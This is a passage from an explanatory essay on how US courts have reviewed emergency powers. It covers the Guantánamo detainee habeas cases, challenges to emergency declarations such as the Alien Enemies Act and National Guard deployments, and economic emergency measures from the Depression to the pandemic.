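| *Rasul v. Bush*, June 2004 | Does the habeas corpus statute cover foreigners at Guantánamo? | 6–3 | Yes | The Pentagon created its own tribunals, and in 2005 Congress barred habeas petitions from Guantánamo |
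| *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, June 2006 | Could the president's military commissions try detainees? | 5–3 | No, and the 2005 law did not affect pending cases | In 2006 Congress authorised new commissions and barred pending petitions too |
| *Boumediene v. Bush*, June 2008 | Do detainees at Guantánamo have a constitutional right to habeas corpus? | 5–4 | Yes, so the 2006 bar was invalid | Trial judges began to decide petitions |

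### Four defeats in four years

Yaser Hamdi grew up in Saudi Arabia but was an American citizen by birth. An Afghan militia captured him in 2001 and handed him to American forces, who sent him to Guantánamo and then, after learning he was a citizen, to a Navy jail in Virginia. For 21 months the government barred him from communicating with anyone outside. Its only evidence was a statement by a Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the case, who claimed that Hamdi had surrendered with a Taliban unit. Hamdi's father said his son had gone to Afghanistan to do relief work.

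In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), only Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the government's whole position. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, held that Congress had authorised the detention of people who fought for the Taliban, but that a citizen such as Hamdi must have a fair chance to rebut the accusation before a neutral decision-maker. Two others thought Congress had not authorised the detention, but joined O'Connor so that a majority would support a hearing. The remaining two dissented, arguing that the government had to charge Hamdi with a crime or release him unless Congress suspended habeas corpus.

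O'Connor wrote that "a state of war is not a blank check for the President", but the hearing she described gave prisoners only modest protection. The government could rely on hearsay, its evidence could be presumed correct unless the prisoner disproved it, and a military tribunal might be allowed to hold the hearing instead of a court.

On the same day, in *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Court ruled that foreigners held at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in federal court. The military was holding about 650 people there. Nine days later the Pentagon announced tribunals of the kind O'Connor had suggested. By early 2005 they had reviewed 558 prisoners and decided that 38 should no longer count as enemy combatants. The prisoners had no lawyers and might never learn the most serious allegations against them.

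Congress then passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which barred habeas petitions from Guantánamo and left prisoners with a limited appeal, mainly about whether the tribunals had followed their own rules. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, already had a case pending. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court held that the Act did not apply to his case, partly because Congress had rejected wording that would have covered pending cases. It also held that his military commission was unlawful. The commission could exclude him from his trial and convict him on evidence he never saw, and the government had not shown a practical need to depart so far from the rules for courts-martial.

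These rulings on Guantánamo interpreted statutes, so Congress could change the law, and did so within four months. The Military Commissions Act of 2006 closed the courts to pending petitions "without exception". Oxford University Press' *Boumediene v. Bush* recounts that Senator Arlen Specter voted for the final bill despite believing that parts of the scheme were unconstitutional, then urged the Court to strike it down. His vote complicates process-based review, because a legislator who votes for a measure may not think it lawful.

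Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian living in Bosnia, arrived at Guantánamo in January 2002. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court held that the Constitution itself entitled him to habeas corpus, because the United States had complete control of the base even if Cuba was formally sovereign. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that otherwise the president and Congress could "switch the Constitution on or off at will". The Court also found that the limited appeal was not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus, since it did not let a prisoner introduce new evidence of innocence or ask for release. Linda Greenhouse of The New York Times called the decision the administration's third consecutive rebuff over Guantánamo. The ruling came 77 months after Boumediene's arrival, a longer wait than in any of the eight wartime cases from the Civil War to 1946.

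### What the winners got

Hamdi never had his hearing, and no judge ever tested the evidence against him. In October 2004 the government flew him to Saudi Arabia after he agreed to give up his American citizenship. The ruling probably led to his release, since until then the government had insisted on holding him indefinitely.

José Padilla, an American arrested at a Chicago airport in 2002 over an alleged plot to explode a radioactive bomb, waited longer than Hamdi. An appeals court ordered the military to release him in 2003. The Supreme Court reversed that order on the day it ruled for Hamdi. Padilla's lawyer had sued in New York while Padilla was in a military jail in South Carolina, so the Court made him sue again. In late 2005, as his case approached the Supreme Court a second time, the government charged him with other crimes in an ordinary court, and the justices declined to review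 his military detention.

A second military commission, under the 2006 law, convicted Hamdan of supporting terrorism but gave him a sentence so short that he was back in Yemen by the end of 2008. An appeals court threw out the conviction four years later.

A trial judge ordered Boumediene's release in November 2008, and France accepted him the following May. Fawzi al-Odah, a Kuwaiti, was a petitioner in both *Rasul* and *Boumediene* and won both times. But a trial judge then rejected his own petition, and he stayed at Guantánamo until November 2014.

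Seventeen Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority in China, won their cases without a dispute over the evidence because the government conceded that they were not enemy combatants. In October 2008 a judge ordered the government to release them into the United States, since they feared persecution in China and few other countries would accept them. The appeals court blocked the order, ruling that detainees who win their cases have no constitutional right to enter the country, as Justia's *Qassim v. Trump* (2019) explains. The last three Uighurs left for Slovakia at the end of 2013, five years after winning.

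### How later petitions fared

*No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, 2012) examined trial judges' decisions on 46 Guantánamo detainees, excluding the Uighurs. Judges granted 20 of the 34 petitions decided before July 13, 2010, but only one of the 12 decided afterward. On that date, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court responsible for Guantánamo cases, decided *Al-Adahi v. Obama*.

Mohammed Al-Adahi was a Yemeni who had stayed in Afghanistan with his brother-in-law, a close associate of bin Laden. According to Quimbee's *Mohammed Al-Adahi v. Barack Obama*, Al-Adahi met bin Laden twice, moved into a guesthouse used by al-Qaeda recruits, and attended one of the group's training camps. The trial judge found that this did not make him part of al-Qaeda. The appeals court reversed, holding that the judge should have weighed the facts together instead of asking whether each was enough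 by itself.

As a matter of probability, the appeals court was right that two facts can together show that membership is more likely than not, even if neither does alone. Suppose the odds that a prisoner belonged to al-Qaeda start at 1 to 4, and that members were three times as likely as other people to stay in a certain guesthouse and three times as likely to attend a certain camp. Either fact alone raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Both together raise them to 9 to 4, or 69%. However, multiplying the odds this way requires the two facts to be independent evidence. If both come from one interrogation report and the report is wrong, the government has proved neither.

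The next important ruling made such reports harder to reject. Adnan Latif, another Yemeni, said he had travelled to the region for treatment of a head injury. A trial judge found the government's main interrogation report unreliable and granted his petition in August 2010. In October 2011 the D.C. Circuit set that decision aside, holding that judges must presume officials recorded an interrogation accurately unless the prisoner shows otherwise. Judges need not presume that the prisoner's statements were true, but Latif's complaint was that the report had garbled his, and a prisoner can seldom prove what an interpreter got wrong years earlier.

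The Supreme Court had already declined to review *Al-Adahi*. In June 2012 it also declined, without giving reasons, to hear appeals from Latif and six other detainees, which left the appeals court's rules in place. Latif died at Guantánamo that September.

Denbeaux, who represented detainees, and his colleagues conclude that the D.C. Circuit had made the review promised in *Boumediene* meaningless. They found that trial judges rejected 40% of the government's most common allegations before the circuit's decision in *Al-Adahi* and 14% afterwards. Wittes (2012), in *Comments on the New Seton Hall Report*, agrees that the decision changed outcomes but objects that fewer wins for detainees do not make review meaningless. Courts often defer to agencies on questions of fact, and many of the detainees who lost may have belonged to enemy forces.

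The dates of the decisions partly support Wittes. Detainees won 12 of the first 17 cases and eight of the next 17, so their success rate was falling before *Al-Adahi*, perhaps because the government's weakest cases came up early. But they also won three of the last four cases before the ruling, and a gradual change in the mix of prisoners can't easily explain a drop from there to one in 12. The trial judges saw the same kinds of evidence before and after the ruling, but afterward they had to give the government more benefit of the doubt. It is harder to say whether the earlier or later decisions were more accurate, because nobody has an independent record of who was a member.

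Detainees have won very little since those rulings. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claims of an Algerian whom the military had held since 2002, according to Justia's *Ali v. Trump* (2020). Abdulsalam al-Hela filed his petition in 2005 and lost his appeal 18 years later, according to Justia's *Abdulsalam Ali Al-Hela v. Joseph Biden* (2023). Asadullah Haroon Gul, an Afghan, was a rare exception: he won his case in October 2021 and went home the next June.

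### Did the courts change the policy?

Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of constitutional law, argues that these cases reveal a "new judicial deference". In earlier wars, judges deferred by refusing to look closely at what the government was doing. After September 11, they ruled against the government on questions of principle but gave it time to revise its policy while the prisoners who had sued remained in detention. A revised policy led to years more litigation. On this account, the administration did not need to defy the courts because the rulings required so little immediate change. Scheppele still credits the courts with being a "slow-motion brake" on the government.

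Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, gives the courts more credit in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argues that judges were one part of a network that also included journalists, human rights lawyers, inspectors general, military lawyers and Congress. Reporters exposed secret programs, lawyers used the disclosures to sue, and rulings forced the administration to ask Congress for authority. President Obama kept much of what he inherited in 2009. Goldsmith thinks he did so because these institutions had already changed the policies and made them more legitimate.

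Under both accounts, therefore, much of the policy would survive. They differ on whether the rulings caused the changes that did occur, and the number of prisoners cannot settle this. The population fell from about 650 in June 2004 to about 270 in June 2008, before any judge had ordered the release of a Guantánamo prisoner. Officials may have let people go to avoid defending weak cases in court, which would support Goldsmith, or because allied governments asked for their citizens back. Internal records of why each man left would help distinguish these explanations, as would evidence on whether men with approaching hearings left sooner than similar prisoners without them.

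*Hamdi* and *Padilla* support Goldsmith's view, since the government ended both military detentions when it faced further review. The timing of broader policy changes is harder to interpret. Scheppele notes that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice began to win internal disputes with Vice President Dick Cheney late in Bush's presidency, so policy might have softened without the courts. But rulings can also help one side in such a dispute. *Hamdan* held that minimum standards in the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda prisoners. Ten weeks later, Bush moved 14 men from secret CIA prisons to Guantánamo and said the decision had put the future of the CIA program in question.

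The rulings may also have led the government to detain people elsewhere. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that three foreigners at Bagram, an American air base in Afghanistan, could not seek habeas corpus, even though they said they had been captured outside Afghanistan. If officials sent prisoners to Bagram whom they would otherwise have sent to Guantánamo, *Boumediene* changed where the government detained people more than how it detained them.

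By July 2026, 15 detainees from the war on terror remained at Guantánamo, according to Crawford (2026) in *Guantánamo’s “legal black hole” remains US headache*. There were still 15 in October, when Amnesty International's *USA* (2026) reported that the government had cleared three of them for release years earlier. One of the 15 is Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had tortured and who was one of the 14 men Bush moved after *Hamdan*. Finley (2026), in *Man accused of ties to bin Laden and tortured after 9/11*, reports that the hearing to review his detention that September lasted about 20 minutes. He had been at Guantánamo for 20 years without charges, and even if he were approved for transfer, the search for a country to accept him would only then begin and was expected to take years.

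## Will a court decide whether the emergency is real?

The Guantánamo cases were about what a government may do in an emergency, and nobody seriously disputed that the September 11 attacks had created one. In other cases, challengers claim that the danger is invented or ended long ago. If no court will hear these claims, a president can gain emergency powers just by signing a declaration.

American judges can draw on two lines of precedent. Under the older one, the executive's finding that an emergency exists is final or nearly so, while under the other, a court can examine the facts itself.

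### When the president's word is final

During the War of 1812, Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, ignored an order to report for federal service. A court-martial fined him $96, and when he did not pay, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his property. Mott sued to get it back. A 1795 law let the president call out the militia if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion, and Mott argued that nobody had shown such a danger existed.

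In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and that his decision binds everyone else. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that a militia is useless against a sudden attack if each soldier can demand proof before obeying. He added that the president's evidence might fall short of strict legal proof or be too sensitive to disclose. The need for secrecy can arise in almost any security emergency, but the need for instant obedience applies only to people under military command, not to a company suing the government.

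The *Prize Cases* (1863) extended this deference to the existence of a war. Lincoln had blockaded Southern ports in April 1861, before Congress met, and the Navy captured merchant ships for breaking the blockade. The shipowners argued that a blockade is lawful only in a war, and that there was no war because Congress had not declared one. The Court ruled 5–4 for the government. Justice Robert Grier wrote that the president had to decide whether the rebellion was serious enough to treat the Confederates as wartime enemies. He also wrote that the justices could not pretend to be ignorant of a war the whole world knew about. The Court could easily defer when it could see the war for itself, so the case is weak guidance about a danger that only the president claims to see.

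The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, which gives modern judges another reason not to decide whether one is real. This mattered in the lawsuits over President Trump's border wall. In February 2019 Congress approved $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, much less than Trump had requested. He declared an emergency so that the administration could also spend $3.6 billion of military construction money. His own remarks that day made the case for a real emergency look weak. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this," and explained that he wanted to build the wall faster.

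In April 2020 Judge Trevor McFadden in Washington dismissed a challenge to Trump's emergency declaration as a political question, partly because the National Emergencies Act gave him no standard for judging it. The judges who ruled against the border wall relied on limits Congress had set on spending, not on a finding that there was no emergency. Judge Haywood Gilliam in California held in December 2019 that the wall could not be built with military construction money because it was not military construction necessary to support the armed forces. An appeals court agreed in October 2020. In Texas, Judge David Briones ruled that Trump could not use the declaration to get around Congress's spending decision, but an appeals court reversed because the challengers had no standing to sue. Construction continued during the appeals, until President Biden ended the emergency and paused the work in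 January 2021.

### When judges look at the facts

The First World War brought so many people to Washington that Congress imposed rent control there in 1919, declaring it necessary because of an emergency growing out of the war. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the 1921 opinion upholding the law. Congress then kept extending the law, and the owners of the Chastleton, an apartment building, challenged an order to cut their rents.

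In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency can stop operating when the emergency ends, and that a court may not ignore an obvious mistake in what Congress has declared. From what the justices knew, he thought the law had lapsed by 1924. But the rent order at issue dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for a trial court to determine what conditions were like then.

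Holmes was willing to second-guess Congress, which deserves at least as much deference from judges as a president acting alone. But the facts at issue were rents and vacancies, which a court can measure without secret intelligence.

*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) arose after a huge oil discovery in East Texas drove down the price of crude. Governor Ross Sterling wanted producers to pump less. In August 1931 he declared martial law in four counties, claiming that they were in a state of insurrection, and sent the National Guard to shut the wells. After a federal court temporarily blocked the state's regular production limits, he had the troops enforce limits of his own. The trial court found that there had been no insurrection or riot and that the civil courts had stayed open. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Sterling, holding that courts decide whether an executive has exceeded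 the limits of military discretion.

But Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes did not reject *Martin*. He accepted that a governor's decision to call out troops was conclusive. He then reviewed how Sterling had used them and found nothing in the situation that justified using soldiers to regulate oil wells. A president can therefore cite *Sterling* to defend a declaration, while a challenger can cite it against a measure the emergency did not require.

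Vermeule's *Holmes on emergencies* builds a general theory from Holmes's opinions. On this theory, whether an emergency exists and whether it has ended are questions of fact. Judges should treat the executive's view as important information but decide for themselves, and should announce their answer as early as they can. While the emergency lasts, the government can do anything the circumstances warrant, unless Congress has limited the executive. Once it ends, judges declare it over and the extra powers lapse, which Vermeule calls "ex post sunsetting".

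This theory is surprising coming from a leading defender of deference. Posner and Vermeule want judges to defer because judges know too little about threats, and that ignorance should matter most when judges decide whether a threat exists at all. The theory would also let judges counter the ratchet effect by ending an emergency that Congress lacks the votes to end.

Vermeule does not fully endorse the theory, but he calls it the best version of a strategy in which judges regulate emergencies case by case. Courts following that strategy usually defer at first and reassert themselves later. Holmes would have them reassert themselves sooner.

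Holmes's record fits the theory imperfectly, and Vermeule acknowledges that Holmes was "suggestive but not systematic". In *Moyer v. Peabody* (1909), Colorado's governor had declared an insurrection and detained a union leader during a miners' strike. Holmes treated the governor's declaration as conclusive.

Still, a judge who declares an emergency over is easier to defend than one who decides in the first week that it never began, because a judge ruling later has more evidence and a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic. A court that applied *Chastleton* today could begin by reviewing the Iran emergency declared in 1979. That would be a bold step, since Vermeule reports that the doctrine behind Holmes's opinions became a second-tier constitutional idea after 1937.

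### Is a gang an invasion?

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war. It also applies if a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the president publicly proclaims it. On March 14, 2025, Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States in league with Venezuela's government, and that its Venezuelan members were subject to immediate removal.

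The next day Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington ordered a halt, but planes carrying people to El Salvador were already in the air, and the government did not turn them around. In *The end of the alien enemies*, Vladeck calls this defiance of the order, which the government denies. The Venezuelans on board spent four months in a Salvadoran prison.

In April the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. J.G.G.* to lift Boasberg's orders, holding that the detainees had to file habeas petitions in the districts where the government was holding them. But all nine justices agreed that the detainees could go to court, and the majority required the government to warn them early enough to do so.

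Less than two weeks later, the government appeared ready to remove a group from Texas without adequate warning. The group's lawyers filed *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* on a Wednesday. The Supreme Court blocked the removals at 12:52 a.m. that Saturday, whereas Lakhdar Boumediene waited more than six years for his ruling.

Neither decision settled whether there had been an invasion. On September 2, 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, ruled 2–1 that there had not. *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) explains that the panel reached this conclusion on the government's own facts. The judges held that a gang's crimes, without some military action, were neither an invasion nor a predatory incursion, so they did not have to decide what Venezuela's president had ordered or whether American intelligence was right.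 This approach largely avoids the objection that judges know too little about foreign threats.

The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, also objected to the proclamation on the grounds that presidents had used the Act only against all the citizens of an enemy country, never against a subset.

The full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and then dismissed the appeal on August 13, 2026. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explained for the majority in *W.M.M. v. Trump* that the government had by then removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, as the Supreme Court had said it could. No court had certified a class of other detainees, so the judges had no one left in the case to help.

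Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have upheld the proclamation. He relied on *Martin*, the *Prize Cases* and *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). In *Ludecke*, the Supreme Court let the government remove a German under the Act three years after Germany surrendered. The detainees' lawyer had conceded that a court cannot look behind Congress's declaration of war. Ho thought it would be strange for judges to accept Congress's word about a war but not the president's word about an invasion, when the same sentence of the Act covers both.

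The wording of the Act suggests an answer. When Congress declares war, the declaration itself creates the legal state of war, so there is nothing further to check. An invasion is an event, and the Act requires both the event and the president's proclamation of it. If the proclamation were enough, the words about invasion would do no work. *Ludecke* also left judges free to interpret the Act, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *J.G.G.*

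Vladeck argues that the administration lost badly despite the dismissal. By every public indication, it has removed nobody under the Act since March 15, 2025. While it was unable to carry out the policy, it asked the Fifth Circuit for a rehearing instead of going straight to the Supreme Court, which suggests that its lawyers expected to lose. But the administration also avoided a binding ruling, so a president could rely on the same proclamation again. In August 2026, Vladeck knew of no remaining case in which the government was appealing a loss under the Act.

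### Is a protest a rebellion?

The National Guard cases have gone further. Guard units normally answer to state governors, but a federal statute lets the president take control of them if there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. After protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, Trump used this statute on June 7, 2025, to call up 4,000 members of the California Guard for 60 days, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). He later did the same on a smaller scale in Oregon and Illinois.

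| Date | Court | Place | Main reason | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2025 | Ninth Circuit | Los Angeles | The president could plausibly claim to be "unable" to execute the law | President |
| October 20, 2025 | Ninth Circuit | Portland | The same, for protests at an immigration building | President, until the court agreed to rehear the case |
| December 10, 2025 | Trial court | Los Angeles | The city was calm when Trump extended the deployment | California |
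| December 23, 2025 | Supreme Court | Chicago | "Regular forces" probably means the military | Illinois |
| October 23, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Los Angeles | There was no plausible case that a rebellion existed | California |

In the first of these rulings, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the West Coast, held that it could review the president's decision, but only to check that his view of the facts and the law was plausible and within a "range of honest judgment". That phrase comes from *Sterling*, as the later Ninth Circuit (2025) decision on Portland notes. Although Sterling lost that case, Trump at first easily passed the test drawn from it. Judge Ronald Gould objected in a dissent quoted by Law & Crime that the test gave presidents almost unfettered power and that courts must enforce the limits Congress sets.

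Judge Charles Breyer's December ruling came closest to Holmes. In Breyer's view, whatever had justified Trump's original order to deploy the National Guard in California no longer did. Trump had extended the deployment in August and again in October. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) reports that Breyer examined each extension separately and found that neither met the statute's conditions, because Los Angeles had long been calm and the local police could handle any protests.

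In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the factual dispute. Two lower courts had rejected the claim of a rebellion in Chicago, according to GBH (2025), and the parties were arguing about how badly protesters had obstructed immigration officers. The Court instead asked for new briefs on the meaning of the statutory phrase "regular forces", and the majority concluded that it probably means the military, not civilian officers. On that reading, the statute requires a president to be unable to execute the law with soldiers, which makes sense only where soldiers may legally execute it. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids soldiers to execute the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and the government had not identified any such permission. The majority said it was not deciding whether courts can review a president's findings.

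Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that Illinois had given up this argument in the lower courts and that the Court had revived it without being asked. He would have accepted Trump's judgment that civilian officers could not cope. The majority may have just thought its reading was correct, but the reading also let it rule against the president without addressing how dangerous Chicago was.

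Because the majority ruled on the meaning of a phrase, its ruling applies to real emergencies as well as doubtful ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, raised this problem. He imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and the army too far away. Under the majority's reasoning, he thought, the president presumably still could not use this part of the statute to call up the Guard.

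The Los Angeles deployment ended after the Ninth Circuit refused to pause Breyer's order. The administration later withdrew its attempt to block that order, after the Illinois ruling, according to the California Attorney General. It also tried to drop its appeal over the original call-up, but Moore (2026), in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*, reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to allow this and insisted on ruling. In the Alien Enemies Act litigation, by contrast, the government had avoided a binding decision by removing the people who sued.

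The Ninth Circuit held that the June 2025 call-up was probably illegal. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a press release from California's governor, quotes the court's finding that the claim of a rebellion fell outside the range of honest judgment. Trump lost under the same lenient test he had passed 16 months earlier, though on a different condition of the statute. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes the court's narrow definition of rebellion but notes that the decision had little immediate effect because the troops had left months before.

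As of December 2026, the Supreme Court has not decided whether judges can review a president's finding that one of the statute's conditions exists. A separate lawsuit over Guard troops in Washington, D.C., was still under way in May, according to the California Attorney General's *Unlawful, Unconstitutional, and Undemocratic* (2026).

### Why the wording of the statute matters

Judges are more willing to apply a statute's specific trigger words than to reject a general declaration. Courts that would not decide whether the border was in a state of emergency did decide whether a wall was military construction. Others decided whether a gang's crimes were an invasion and whether immigration officers were regular forces. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court ruled on what IEEPA authorises without ruling on the declared emergencies. Congress has not defined "emergency", whereas "invasion" and "rebellion"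 have histories that a judge can look up. Judges can also often interpret such words without questioning the president's information.

The pattern has exceptions. The 1795 militia law had a specific trigger, the danger of invasion, and Story still refused to review whether that danger existed. In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit deferred to the president on whether he was "unable" to enforce the law. Judges seem to defer less on what a word means than on how bad conditions are. Whether "regular forces" includes civilian officers does not depend on the scale of the disorder, but whether a president is "unable" to enforce the law does. Breyer and the Ninth Circuit eventually rejected the president's assessment of conditions in Los Angeles, but they were judging street protests that anyone could observe, and they had months of hindsight.

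Presidents can also look for a statute with looser wording. Many emergency powers require only a declaration, so a judge has no other condition to test. For deploying troops, the obvious alternative is the Insurrection Act, which, as Kavanaugh noted, the Illinois ruling did not address. Just Security argues that the majority's reasoning would create obstacles there too. But one section of that Act applies whenever the president "considers" that a rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. A judge who reads those words literally would ask what the president believed, and might never ask whether it was true.

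## How have courts treated economic emergency measures?

Some economic emergency measures, such as taking over a company or restricting whom it may sell to, interfere with property and contracts. During the Depression, owners fought such measures mainly by claiming constitutional rights, and often lost. Since 2020, challengers have had more success by arguing that Congress never authorised the measure, including in two cases worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

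### Debts and gold in the 1930s

In April 1933, as farmers and homeowners across the state were losing their property, Minnesota passed a law that let courts delay foreclosures until as late as May 1935. The Home Building and Loan Association, a lender, had already bought the Blaisdell family's Minneapolis house at a foreclosure sale, and the family had until May 1933 to buy it back. A state court gave them two more years, on condition that they pay the lender $40 a month, about the house's rental value.

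The Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and this law plainly changed what the lender had bargained for. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power", but that an emergency may be the occasion for using a power the state already has. In his view, states always keep some power to protect the vital interests of the public, and people make contracts subject to it. He found that the law met five conditions:

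1. Minnesota faced a real emergency.
2. The law protected a basic interest of society and did not simply favor particular individuals.
3. The relief suited the emergency.
4. Its terms were reasonable, since borrowers still owed the whole debt with interest and paid rent in the meantime.
5. It was temporary.

Hughes cited the Washington rent case, *Chastleton*, for the rule that a court can always ask whether the emergency still exists.

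Justice George Sutherland replied in dissent that the framers wrote the contracts clause to stop states from passing debtor relief laws, as they had during the hard times of the 1780s. He argued that an emergency could therefore hardly excuse a state from following the clause, and that judges must uphold the Constitution's provisions "when they pinch as well as when they comfort". Sutherland had the stronger historical argument, but Hughes's conditions did limit what states could do. Four months later the Court unanimously struck down an Arkansas law that put life insurance payouts beyond the reach of creditors, because the law had no time limit and gave the creditors nothing in return.

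*Blaisdell* is also weaker support for executive emergency powers than it may appear, because a legislature had passed the law at issue and judges set the terms for each borrower.

The Gold Clause Cases of February 1935 concerned a federal measure with much higher stakes. Many bonds promised payment in gold or its equivalent, to protect lenders against a fall in the dollar. In March 1933 Roosevelt declared a banking emergency, and in April he ordered people to hand in their gold, using the law that IEEPA later replaced for peacetime emergencies. Congress cancelled the gold clauses that June. Roosevelt then raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. Without the cancellation, a railroad bound by a gold clause would have owed $1.69 for every dollar it had borrowed.

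The Court upheld the cancellation for private debts, again 5–4, reasoning that Congress controls the currency and that private contracts cannot limit that control. In the case on the government's own bonds, John Perry demanded $16,931.25 for a $10,000 bond. Eight of the nine justices thought Congress had no power to break the government's promise to pay in gold, but Perry still got only $10,000. Hughes reasoned that Perry had lost nothing, because he could not lawfully have kept the gold and his dollars bought as much as before.

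The Supreme Court agreed with Perry on the law but awarded him no remedy. Even if it had awarded one, Roosevelt might not have complied, because he had drafted a radio address announcing that he would not carry out an adverse decision.

Three months later the Court ruled unanimously against the government in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had declared a national emergency and let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries. By 1935 there were more than 500 codes. The Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, had broken the poultry code by, among other things, letting customers choose their own chickens. In overturning their convictions, Hughes wrote that "extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power". The Court held that Congress had given the president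 lawmaking power with almost no guidance, and that local poultry sales were beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce.

*Schechter* is hard to reconcile with the theory that courts uphold whatever Congress and the president have agreed on. The theory's defenders can answer that Congress had agreed to very little, since it left the contents of the codes to the president and industry groups. The ruling also came late, when the codes had governed American business for nearly two years and the Act was due to expire in 20 days.

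From 1937 on, the Supreme Court upheld almost any economic regulation that had a rational basis, and it stopped striking down federal laws for delegating too much power. Owners could still demand compensation if the government took their property. But a business that wanted to stop a federal measure usually had to argue that no statute authorized it. The steel companies did this successfully in *Youngstown*.

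### The pandemic orders

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from housing with federal support. After that ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a broader one on its own authority, relying on a 1944 law. The law lets the agency act against the spread of disease between states and lists fumigation and pest extermination as examples of what it may do. In May 2021 a trial judge in Washington ruled that the law did not authorise a ban on evictions, but suspended the ruling during the appeal. A group led by the Alabama Association of Realtors asked the Supreme Court to let the ruling take effect.

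On June 29 the Court voted 5–4 to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, believed that the CDC had exceeded its authority. But the ban was due to end on July 31, and he thought a few more weeks would help officials distribute the rent assistance that Congress had funded. He said any extension would need a new law.

Congress did not pass a law extending the eviction ban. On August 3 the CDC banned evictions again, this time only in counties with high rates of infection, which covered about 90% of the population. President Biden acknowledged that most of the legal scholars he had heard from expected the new order to fail in court, but he said the lawsuit would at least give officials more time to hand out rental assistance. On August 26 the Supreme Court ended the ban, 6–3. The government's reading of the 1944 law seemed to the majority to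 have no limit, and they asked whether it would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

If the danger had decided the result, the government should have won in August, when the legal question was the same as in June and the epidemic was worse. By then, however, Congress had had its chance to act, and the executive had ignored a plain warning about what would happen if it went ahead alone. The government still kept the policy in place for three more weeks.

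In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or weekly tests. The rule covered 84 million people. OSHA issued it under a power to make emergency rules without the usual public consultation if workers face a "grave danger". In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked the rule 6–3 in January 2022, when infections were near their pandemic peak. The majority reasoned that Congress had let OSHA regulate the dangers of work, but that people could catch COVID-19 anywhere they gathered.

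On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals and clinics that take federal health insurance money. Congress had let the government set conditions on that money to protect patients. Both cases involved the same epidemic, so the different results must have come from the statutes.

The statute's text made *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) a closer case. A 2003 law lets the secretary of education "waive or modify" the rules on student aid in a national emergency, and President Trump had declared one over COVID-19. The Biden administration tried to use this law to cancel up to $20,000 of debt for each eligible borrower, about $430 billion in all. The Court ruled 6–3 that a power to modify rules does not extend to rewriting a whole program. The government had argued that an emergency law exists to give officials discretion in situations nobody foresaw. Justice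 Elena Kagan agreed in dissent, arguing that Congress had written the law broadly on purpose and that the majority was substituting its own view of how much power an official should have.

### The major questions doctrine

These rulings apply a rule of interpretation called the major questions doctrine, which requires an executive claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly authorised it. A possible reading of the statute is not enough, even if it would justify a smaller measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that judges are especially suspicious when an agency discovers a sweeping new power in an old law.

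The major questions doctrine changes how courts read ambiguous statutes. If a law lets an official "regulate" a market, for example, it may be unclear whether the official can close it. A deferential court would accept the official's reasonable reading, but a court applying the doctrine rules against the official unless Congress clearly granted the power. This matters a great deal for emergency statutes because their wording is general.

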